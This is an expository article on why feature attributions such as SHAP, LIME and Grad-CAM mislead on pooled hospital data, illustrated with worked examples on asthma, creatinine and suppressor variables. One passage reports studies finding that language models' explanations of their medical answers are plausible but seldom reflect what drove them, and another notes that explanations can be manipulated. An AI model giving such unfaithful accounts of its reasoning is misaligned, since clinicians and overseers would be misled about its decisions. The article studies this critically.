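# Misleading feature attributions in heterogeneous biomedical data, and how clinical expertise can check them

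## What post-hoc explanations claim, and what makes medical data heterogeneous

Researchers and hospitals use machine-learning models to estimate the likelihood of a disease or outcome from a patient's records or images. Many of these models are too complex for a person to follow, so developers use a separate procedure after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of the model's output. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input, such as a laboratory value, a word or an image region, a number for its contribution to a prediction. These numbers are hard to interpret for medical data because the data are usually heterogeneous, meaning that they come from hospitals, machines and patient groups that differ in ways that may have little to do with the disease.

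### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum of risk factors. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, and guessing gives 0.5.) The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

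The rule matched the records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Outside hospital, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home without the care that had made their risk look low.

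The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks for asthma, but they abandoned the networks because nobody could inspect one to find out what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let anyone correct it by changing a single weight.

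Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained a new model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up one term for each of 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features, and a reader can inspect every term as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed, and the team suspects that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. In both projects, people found such patterns by reading the model directly, without a post-hoc method. But reading the model was not enough to explain the asthma pattern. None of the 46 features records a stay in intensive care, so someone had to know how hospitals treat people with asthma.

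### Four questions behind one number

Suppose a clinician sees "asthma: lowers risk" beside a prediction. There are at least four questions the clinician might take that line to answer, and in the pneumonia data the answers come apart:

1. What does the model compute? It predicts a lower risk when the record contains asthma.
2. What is associated with the outcome? Asthmatic patients in these records did die less often, given the care they received.
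3. What causes the outcome? Intensive care lowered the risk of death. Asthma did not.
4. What should the clinician change in the patient? Nothing that the line points to. The decision at stake was admission, and the line points the wrong way.

A feature attribution directly addresses only the first question. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the results become causal only under assumptions about the origin of the data that researchers rarely state. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations in medicine but concede that an explanation has a causal reading only if the model itself is causal. Even the second question cannot always be answered from the first, because widely used methods can credit a feature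 that is statistically independent of the outcome, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

Treatment variables still cause the same problem as in the 1990s. In *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, Attieh, Al Hazzouri and colleagues (2026) review models that predict heart damage from cancer drugs. One model, built from data on 4,960 patients on immunotherapy, included the absence of ACE inhibitors or diuretics, two common kinds of heart and blood-pressure drug, among its reported features. The reviewers think this absence is more likely a sign of the state of a patient's heart, or of whether a doctor saw a reason to prescribe, than a cause of later damage. A clinician who took it as an answer to the fourth question might start or stop a drug because of it.

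Some papers now caution against reading feature importance as causal, including a fertility study, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which warns that a high importance for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that changing either would change the chance of a live birth. The guidance article *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* is less cautious and presents attribution as a way to turn predictions into clinical insights. Its example is a study of *E. coli* infections in intensive care, where sedative use ranked among the most influential predictors. Sedative use could have ranked highly because it identified patients who were ill enough to need a ventilator.

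### How the methods assign credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output for someone who knows only the features in the subset $S$. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is

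$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected prediction when $j$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. The sum is therefore the average change from adding $j$, taken over all orderings.

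An invented model with two features illustrates how this works. Its average predicted risk of death is 11%. For an 80-year-old patient with asthma, the expected prediction is 20% given age alone, 7% given asthma alone, and 12% given both.

| Order of arrival | Age adds | Asthma adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 20 − 11 = +9 | 12 − 20 = −8 |
| Asthma first | 12 − 7 = +5 | 7 − 11 = −4 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +7 | −6 |

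The values 11, 7 and −6 add up to 12, the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine it with two other properties: an absent feature receives zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

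SHAP values for real models have to be approximated, since 46 features have about 70 trillion subsets. Most models also cannot run with blanks in the input, so the software fills in the absent features with values from a background dataset of other patients. The choice of those patients affects the result. For example, in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. A patient with exactly average blood pressure therefore gets zero for blood pressure, however heavily the model weights it.

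LIME works by fitting a simpler model, a local surrogate, around one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Describe the case by parts that one can switch on or off, such as words in a note or patches of an image.
2. Switch off random selections of parts to make many altered copies, and run the original model on each copy.
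3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with non-zero weights for at most $K$ parts. Those weights are the explanation.

In their medical example, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. The surrogate has to agree with the model only near this one patient, and a feature that matters there may matter little elsewhere. If the model is strongly non-linear even in that neighbourhood, a faithful linear surrogate may not exist. LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee found a way of weighting the altered copies that makes the surrogate's fitted weights equal to Shapley values, though LIME's usual weighting does not.

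Images usually get a heat map. A convolutional network, the standard type for images for many years, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016), starts from the score $y$ for one class, say pneumonia, and computes how much that score would change with a slight change at each position $(i,j)$ of each map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer. Averaging these gradients over the $Z$ positions of a map gives the map one weight:

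$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the disease. Finally, it stretches the resulting grid $L$ to the size of the picture and overlays it as colour.

The grid is also coarse. It measured 14 by 14 cells in two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a chest radiograph 35 centimetres wide, each cell would span 2.5 centimetres, which is wider than many lung nodules. Cinà and colleagues add that a single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a glucose value, which means the same thing to the clinician as it does in the record. When the colour falls on a kidney, the clinician cannot tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place.

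It is not surprising that the three methods disagree, because they measure different things (an average over subsets, the slope of a fitted line, and a gradient inside a network). Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician expects, regardless of what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflated the two. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration define them separately for medical devices.

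Lago and colleagues give an example of fidelity without plausibility, in which a hypothetical classifier tells sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights this background but not the tumour would look absurd to a radiologist, yet it would correctly show what the classifier uses. The asthma graph is another example, since it showed exactly what the pneumonia model computed but contradicted what any doctor would expect.

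Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems whose explanations can be plausible without being faithful. In these systems, a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies a reason for each prediction. The generator learns to produce convincing reasons, but nothing makes them reflect how the model reached its prediction. Explanations that language models write for their own answers are also post-hoc. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that on medical questions these were often plausible but weakly faithful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19.2% of the symptoms that models cited had driven the answer.

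Clinicians cannot judge an explanation's fidelity to the model by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human approval measures plausibility. Better decisions by users do not prove fidelity either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the explanations that look better, and their performance improves, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer.

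The order of testing therefore matters. Lago and colleagues recommend evaluating both properties independently, but they also propose checking plausibility before fidelity and dropping explanations that fail. Applied strictly, that order would discard the heat map of the background information, the only explanation that shows that the classifier is faulty. Fidelity is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg note that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs.

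### Where medical data differ

Hospitals differ in the patients they treat and in what they record as the outcome. The heart-damage studies that Attieh and colleagues reviewed covered different patient populations and defined the outcome differently, from heart-muscle dysfunction under varying criteria to any major cardiac event. Most were conducted within a single institution or health system. A model trained on pooled records like these would learn to predict several outcomes that share one label, and its feature attributions would reflect a mix of those outcomes.

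Scanners, assays and measuring software also add differences. In one study of 94 chemotherapy patients in the same review, AI software put the average strain of the heart muscle (how far it shortens with each beat) at −15.9%, while the conventional method gave −19.0%. If one hospital uses the software and another does not, the strain value partly reflects which hospital measured it. Equipment settings can also change the explanation alone. When Lago and colleagues lowered the X-ray dose in synthetic mammograms, the heat maps changed but the model's accuracy stayed stable.

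The relation between a feature and the outcome can also reverse between patient subgroups. In the pneumonia model, risk rose with age among patients without cancer but fell with age among those with cancer, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ. An average importance for age therefore describes neither group well.

Care practice produced the asthma rule, and it also determines which tests a patient gets. The pneumonia records listed a value as 0 if it was missing or if staff assumed it was normal. Most patients had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model lowered their predicted risk accordingly, presumably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look well. Heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and no recorded value lay between 40 and 120. An attribution to heart rate in a patient with a 0 therefore reflects someone's judgement that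 the pulse was normal.

Filling the gaps with estimates does not solve this. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, took 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete data, hid every combination of four costly kinds of test, and predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Under five ways of handling the gaps, between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to the hidden tests. When all four were hidden, the share was 28% to 45%. Explicitly indicating in the model's input which tests were missing gave the lowest share, but no strategy brought it to zero, and the share also depended on the reference used for the attribution. This attribution is wrong as a statement about the patient, because the filled-in values were not measurements, although it could be defended as faithful in a narrow sense,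 because the model did compute with those values.

Kamalov's data also mix several types: brain scans, spinal-fluid proteins, a genotype and cognitive tests. A count of gene copies (0, 1 or 2) therefore appears alongside many measurements of cortical thickness. The analyst has to choose whether to assign credit to each measurement separately or to each test as a whole. Kamalov chose whole tests, which shows how much the MRI contributed but not which part of the brain mattered.

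## How the comparison population and correlated measurements change an attribution

A SHAP value compares a patient with a background dataset. Pooled hospital data offer several possible backgrounds, and two reasonable ones can produce opposite attributions for the same patient and model. If measurements are correlated, the analyst must also choose whether the software accounts for the correlations when it fills in absent features.

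### One patient, two hospitals

In an invented linear model of kidney risk, each additional mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, adds 0.5 to the risk score. The patient's creatinine is 1.3 mg/dL. The average is 0.9 at hospital A and 1.6 at hospital B, which treats more people with kidney disease. The linear formula from the previous section gives a different attribution depending on which hospital's patients are the background.

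| Background | Mean creatinine | Attribution to creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.9 | 0.5 × (1.3 − 0.9) = +0.20 |
| Hospital B | 1.6 | 0.5 × (1.3 − 1.6) = −0.15 |
| Equal pool of both | 1.25 | 0.5 × (1.3 − 1.25) = +0.025 |

"Creatinine raises this patient's risk" and "creatinine lowers this patient's risk" are therefore both correct accounts of the same prediction. The patient's score stays the same, and only the average score used as the starting point differs between the hospitals (creatinine contributes 0.45 to it at A and 0.80 at B). All three attributions describe the model accurately, so fidelity cannot determine which one to show.

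The pooled value is probably the most misleading of the three. A clinician could easily read +0.025 as meaning that the model hardly uses creatinine, when it is the average of two larger values with opposite signs. The same arithmetic applies to non-linear models. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that the SHAP value against many background patients is the average of the values against each of them separately. The result therefore depends on the mix of hospitals in the pool. In this example, the attribution is positive if hospital B supplies fewer than four in seven of the background patients, and negative if it supplies more.

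A neutral background would avoid the problem, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that one may not exist. Zero, an obvious candidate, would give creatinine +0.65 here by comparing the patient with someone who has no creatinine. The article also describes two equivalent models that receive different attributions against a background of zeros because they code gender differently.

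According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training data or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference if the two have similar distributions. That is reasonable for a study that randomly splits one hospital's patients, but it does not cover a model trained at hospital A and explained at hospital B.

### Choosing whom to compare with

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) used a neural network to predict death within fifteen years from US health survey data, with an AUC of 0.872. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man against two comparison populations. Against the general population, age and sex received much of the attribution, because that group included many women and younger people. Against other older men, the effect of sex disappeared and the effect of age shrank. Physical activity became much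 more important, because the man was active and older men tend to be less active than the population as a whole.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee doubt that an epidemiologist would compare a 74-year-old man with everyone. They instead sort the survey's participants into eight clusters by age and sex, using the k-means algorithm, and explain each person's prediction by comparison with a suitable cluster. They recommend clustering on features that are meaningful to the reader but that patients cannot change. Comparing people within these clusters removes most of the attribution to age and sex, and it may also reduce the number of unrealistic patients that the software has to construct.

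They tested the remedy on men aged 62 to 75 by replacing features, in order of attributed importance, with the average for older men and recording how the prediction changed. Attributions from the clustered background did substantially better than those from the general population. However, the replacement values also came from older men, so the test favours explanations that compare older men with each other and does not show that this is the right comparison. Explaining why the model predicts more deaths among older men than in the rest of the population requires the general background, and age should then rank near the top.

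Matching the comparison population on a variable can also hide the model's reliance on that variable. When a patient is compared only with people of the same age, the attribution for age can be near zero even if the model uses age. This is a particular problem in pooled data, where a model may use a hospital's scanner as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. If the analyst compares each patient only with others from the same scanner, the scanner receives almost no attribution and the explanation does not reveal the shortcut.

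*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (Meyer, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates a person's biological age from blood tests, trained on 59,741 samples from healthy people at a Bangkok hospital. To explain one person's result, the team used a matched background of healthy people within about two years of that person's age. They also moved the starting point of the explanation to the person's actual age, so that the attributions describe how the person differs from others of that age. These SHAP values then helped the team cut the model from 34 blood markers to six plus sex, so the choice of background affected the model as well as its explanation.

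Reporting the background takes only a few sentences. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside monitoring system that uses 100 randomly drawn stretches of data as its background. Only 4.4% of all stretches contain an event, so about four or five of the 100 do, and the attributions compare a patient with a mostly event-free background. The developers had called this background "representative" but withdrew that description. A small random sample also adds variation. With 30-case backgrounds, *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* found a mean rank correlation of only 0.592 between SHAP explanations in a breast cancer application.

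A clinician may also want to know what would have to be different for the model to give a better result. For this purpose, *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) builds the background from counterfactuals, which are cases similar to the one being explained that receive the opposite decision. Its main example is a rejected loan application. An explanation that uses the whole training set as background shows how the applicant differs from a typical customer, who may own a house and have held an account for decades. If the background contains only similar applicants whom the model accepted, the explanation shows which differences stand between the applicant and acceptance.

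SHAP values alone do not show in which direction to change a feature, so Albini and colleagues add an arrow for each feature. The arrow points up if the feature's average among the counterfactuals is higher than the applicant's value, and down if it is lower. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to compare a high-risk patient with similar patients whom the model rates as low-risk. The arrows would show how to lower the model's risk score, which may not improve the patient's health. In the pneumonia data of the previous section, for example, the arrow for a patient without asthma would point towards having it, because the model associates asthma with lower risk.

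### When another patient group changes

The background can also carry a change in one group of patients into the explanation of someone in another group. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, show this with synthetic patients in three groups: 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. Two measurements, $X_1$ and $X_2$, determine a response $Y$, which could be a risk score. In the first dataset, every group follows

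$$Y=X_1+0.2X_2.$$

In the second, groups A and B keep this rule, but group C follows $Y=X_1-0.05X_1X_2$.

The team then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where the relationship is the same in both datasets. In the first dataset, SHAP gave both measurements positive values. In the second, the value for $X_1$ was higher and the value for $X_2$ was negative. The team got very similar results when it replaced the neural networks with programs that apply the true formulas, so the difference did not arise simply because the networks had learned group A's rule badly.

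Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw of SHAP. That seems too strong, because a SHAP value describes how a patient's prediction differs from the predictions for a population, and the predictions for nearly half of this population had changed. But their result is a serious problem for anyone who reads the value as a description of how the model behaves for patients like this one. If developers retrain a model on a pooled dataset, a new treatment policy at one hospital could reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP value for a patient at another, even if the model's behaviour for that patient stays the same.

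VARSHAP, the proposed alternative to SHAP, keeps the Shapley averaging but applies it to a different quantity. It makes small random changes to the patient's values and measures how much the model's output varies. It then fixes one feature at its true value and records how far the variance falls. The fall is large if the feature strongly affects the prediction near this patient's values. In the experiment with the three groups, explanations from both VARSHAP and LIME stayed much more stable than SHAP's.

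VARSHAP does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, since variance has no direction. For a linear model with independent changes, the attribution is $-w_j^2$ times the variance of the changes to feature $j$. This formula does not include the patient's value, so in the creatinine example, patients at 0.9 and 3.0 would receive the same attribution. That is a sensible measure of how sensitive the model is to creatinine, but it cannot explain why one patient's score is higher than another's. VARSHAP also still depends partly on the pooled data, because it scales the changes by each feature's variance in the training set. And it changes each feature independently, which Gajewski and colleagues list as a limitation when features are correlated.

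### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

SHAP has the same difficulty with correlated features. There are two common definitions of $v(S)$, the expected output in the Shapley formula. Write $x_S$ for the patient's values on the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the values on the rest, which vary from person to person. Then

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

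Marginal SHAP takes the missing values from any background patients, while conditional SHAP takes them only from people who share the patient's known values. Many papers call the first interventional and the second observational. The two give the same attributions when the features are independent, but medical measurements are rarely independent.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Software for ensembles of decision trees, which are popular models for patient records, offers both marginal values and a version that estimates conditional averages from the paths that training patients took through the trees. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the software uses the marginal version by default whenever the analyst supplies a background dataset. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley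 Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases also default to the marginal version. Many analysts have probably chosen marginal values without noticing.

Marginal SHAP can produce unrealistic cases because it combines values from different patients. Haematocrit, the percentage of blood that consists of red cells, is usually about three times the haemoglobin level in g/dL. If the software keeps an anaemic patient's haemoglobin of 7 g/dL but takes a haematocrit of 45% from a healthy person, the result is a blood count that no real patient would have. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be meaningless, as *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out. That paper gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the software replaces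 absent pixels with black ones, the explanation of a real dog picture will partly reflect this tendency. The paper also cites work in which researchers built a second model that differs from the original only on unrealistic inputs, and used it to manipulate the explanations.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients but can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. For example, suppose a model receives creatinine and cystatin C, two blood markers that both rise when the kidneys filter less. Both are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The model, $f=x_1$, outputs the creatinine value and ignores cystatin C. The patient has a value of 1 on both.

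| What is known | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine only | 1 | 1 |
| Cystatin C only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. A person whose cystatin C is 1 has an expected creatinine of 0.8, so knowing cystatin C alone raises the conditional average from 0 to 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives:

- Marginal: creatinine gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and cystatin C gets 0.
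- Conditional: creatinine gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6, and cystatin C gets ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

The result is odder for a patient with average creatinine (0) and raised cystatin C (1). The model's output is exactly average, and marginal SHAP gives both features zero. Conditional SHAP gives cystatin C +0.4 and creatinine −0.4. These values make some sense as changes in the expected output, because the raised cystatin C predicted a high creatinine and the actual creatinine was lower. But a clinician who saw two opposing bars would surely conclude, wrongly, that the two tests had offset each other in the model's calculation.

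In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal SHAP assigned no importance to BMI. Conditional SHAP assigned it some, and the other features became less important when the team added BMI to the list of features to explain. Conditional SHAP attributions therefore depend partly on which unused variables the analyst includes in the explanation.

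Correlation also shifts attribution between features that the model does use. In a simulation from the same paper, the model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ and the case has a value of 1 on each feature. If the features are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give 1, 2.4 and 2.6, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ look about equally important despite their different weights.

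Pooling hospitals can create such correlations. Suppose two tests are unrelated within each hospital, but hospital B's averages are two standard deviations higher on both. If each hospital contributes half the patients, the tests have a correlation of 0.5 in the pooled data. If a model uses only one of the tests, conditional SHAP would still credit the other, entirely because of the difference between the hospitals. A high result on the unused test suggests that the patient comes from hospital B and so probably has a high result on the test the model uses.

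*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that in practice analysts usually do not know the conditional distribution and have to approximate it. The paper tries using large pretrained models for tables to do this. A poor approximation introduces errors unrelated to the model being explained. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that shapr and xplainfi, two packages that compute conditional importances, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

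### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which version is right. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal SHAP because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the outside world. To find out what an input does, you have to set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone, as in an experiment, and the marginal average does this. They use the same model, $f=x_1$, with two binary features that always agree. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them, although the model ignores one. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was correct, and it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average better.

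*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues the opposite, that marginal explanations are often incorrect because they depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, such as impossible patients. It also shows that they can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature. For example, a model that never receives a patient's ethnicity may still infer it from postcode and language. Marginal SHAP gives ethnicity an attribution of zero, but conditional SHAP can reveal the connection. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

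Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data, so neither is the right choice in general. They describe marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional SHAP as "true to the data", and support their view with two experiments.

The first uses records from a lending company and a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, the team ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is good evidence that conditional SHAP can direct people to features that make no difference to the model. However, the test favors the marginal ranking, because in a linear model the marginal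 SHAP value is by definition the change in the score from setting a feature to its average.

The second experiment used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. It simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. The team then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal SHAP. The lasso had sometimes selected a gene correlated with a true one, and conditional SHAP assigned some of the credit to the true gene.

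The same team found a simpler remedy for the leukaemia result. An elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes, also recovered more true genes than the lasso when both were explained with marginal SHAP. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating what conditional SHAP needed took six hours. Spreading credit across correlated genes also gives credit to genes that merely correlate with a true one, so the ranking is a list of candidates for laboratory tests.

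The distinction seems right but limited. Neither version of SHAP separates causes from associations, so an attribution that is "true to the data" may not show what causes the disease. A feature can also matter to the model without being medically relevant. For example, marginal SHAP credits suppressors, which are unrelated to the outcome but help the model by removing noise from another feature.

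*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, in which the analyst supplies the known causal relations between the features. The software then computes how changing one feature would affect the others. If a common cause drives two features, the result equals marginal SHAP. The kidney markers are an example, since poor filtration raises both, and lowering cystatin C by itself would not change creatinine. If one feature causes the other, the cause can receive credit even though the model does not use it, as body weight could in a model that uses only blood pressure. Analysts often do not know these relations, and in pooled data they may differ between hospitals with different treatment rules.

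Marginal SHAP is usually the better choice for a clinician who wants to know why a model flagged a particular patient, or for an engineer looking for faults. If a mistyped creatinine value caused the flag, the explanation should attribute it to creatinine, not to a correlated test that the model ignores. Conditional SHAP suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, or an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a characteristic its developers left out.

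Researchers should state which version of the Shapley value they computed. Sarpong and Commey also ask for this, citing a catalogue of four definitions for model explanation that give different results even on simple examples.

Grouping correlated features avoids part of the dispute. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) recommends it for cancer records, along with conditional SHAP where feasible. In the worked example, creatinine and cystatin C together receive 1 under either version, so a single bar for "kidney markers" would be the same in both. Meyer and colleagues went further. When two markers had a correlation above 0.5, they kept only the one available in more samples, which cut their list from 34 to 21 before the SHAP ranking. However, a grouped bar doesn't show which test moved the score, and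 the groups can still be correlated with each other, as kidney and heart markers often are.

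## Why features unrelated to the disease receive credit

A feature can receive a large attribution even if it carries no information about the disease by itself. This happens with suppressors, which a model uses to remove noise from another feature. Accurate models often rely on suppressors, and most attribution methods give credit to any feature the model relies on.

### Blood pressure and age

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a high reading may come from the disease or from being older. A model that knows the patient's age can subtract the expected effect of age on blood pressure and diagnose more accurately.

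To put this in numbers, let $z$ be +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the others, with equal numbers of each. Let $a$ be the effect of age on blood pressure, which averages zero and is independent of the disease. The model receives blood pressure, $x_1=z+a$, and age, $x_2=a$, on a scale where average age is 0. The best model is

$$f=x_1-x_2=(z+a)-a=z,$$

which is right for every patient. If $a$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a model with blood pressure alone is right for about 69% of patients. A model with age alone does no better than guessing.

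Since both features average zero, the marginal SHAP values are simply $+x_1$ for blood pressure and $-x_2$ for age.

| Patient | Blood pressure | Age | SHAP value, blood pressure | SHAP value, age | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, older ($a=2$) | 3 | 2 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Diseased, younger ($a=-2$) | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Healthy, older ($a=2$) | 1 | 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

Age is unrelated to the disease. The model uses it only to correct the blood pressure reading, downwards for the older diseased patient and upwards for the younger one. As a result, age seems protective for the older patient. For the younger patient, age seems to be the whole reason for the diagnosis, and blood pressure seems to count against it.

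Looking only at the largest attributions does not solve the problem. Suppose the record holds two blood pressure readings with the same age effect, and the model gives each a weight of one half. The older diseased patient then gets +1.5 for each reading and −2 for age, so age, the unrelated feature, has the largest attribution in magnitude.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a similar example in which a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test despite the doctor's instructions. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. The glucose reading has a baseline of 85, to which diabetes adds 40 points and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 125 means a 99.8% chance of diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but a chance below 0.01% if the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, because breakfast accounts for the extra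 40 points. A high carbohydrate intake therefore gets a negative attribution, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

Blood pressure and glucose are colliders in these examples, meaning each has two causes. The causes are independent in the whole population but become associated among people with the same reading. An accurate model uses that association.

### How pooling creates suppressors

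Pooling data from several hospitals can make the hospital a suppressor variable. Suppose two hospitals measure the same blood marker, but hospital B's assay reads 0.4 units too high. Each hospital supplies half the patients, and the disease rate and the average true marker level (1.0) are the same at both. The best model subtracts 0.4 from the reading whenever the site code is B.

| Patient with a true level of 1.0 | Reading | SHAP value, reading | SHAP value, site code | Total |
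|---|---|---|---|---|
| At hospital A | 1.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| At hospital B | 1.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The two patients are equally ill and get the same score, but the explanation makes it look as if being at hospital A raises the risk and being at hospital B lowers it.

A developer who sees a site code receive credit will probably suspect a shortcut, often rightly. If hospital B were a referral centre with more severe cases, the model could use the code to guess the diagnosis, and the code would also receive credit. Removing it might then make the model more reliable elsewhere. In the assay example, removing it would make everyone at hospital B look sicker than they are. The attribution does not distinguish these situations, but comparing how common the disease is at each hospital would help. If hospitals differ in both their assays and their patients, the model may use the site code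 both to correct for the assay and to guess the diagnosis.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between confounders, which can make a model fail when an association changes, and suppressors, which often improve the model. In their experiment, heat maps highlighted a watermark on photographs whether or not it was associated with the label.

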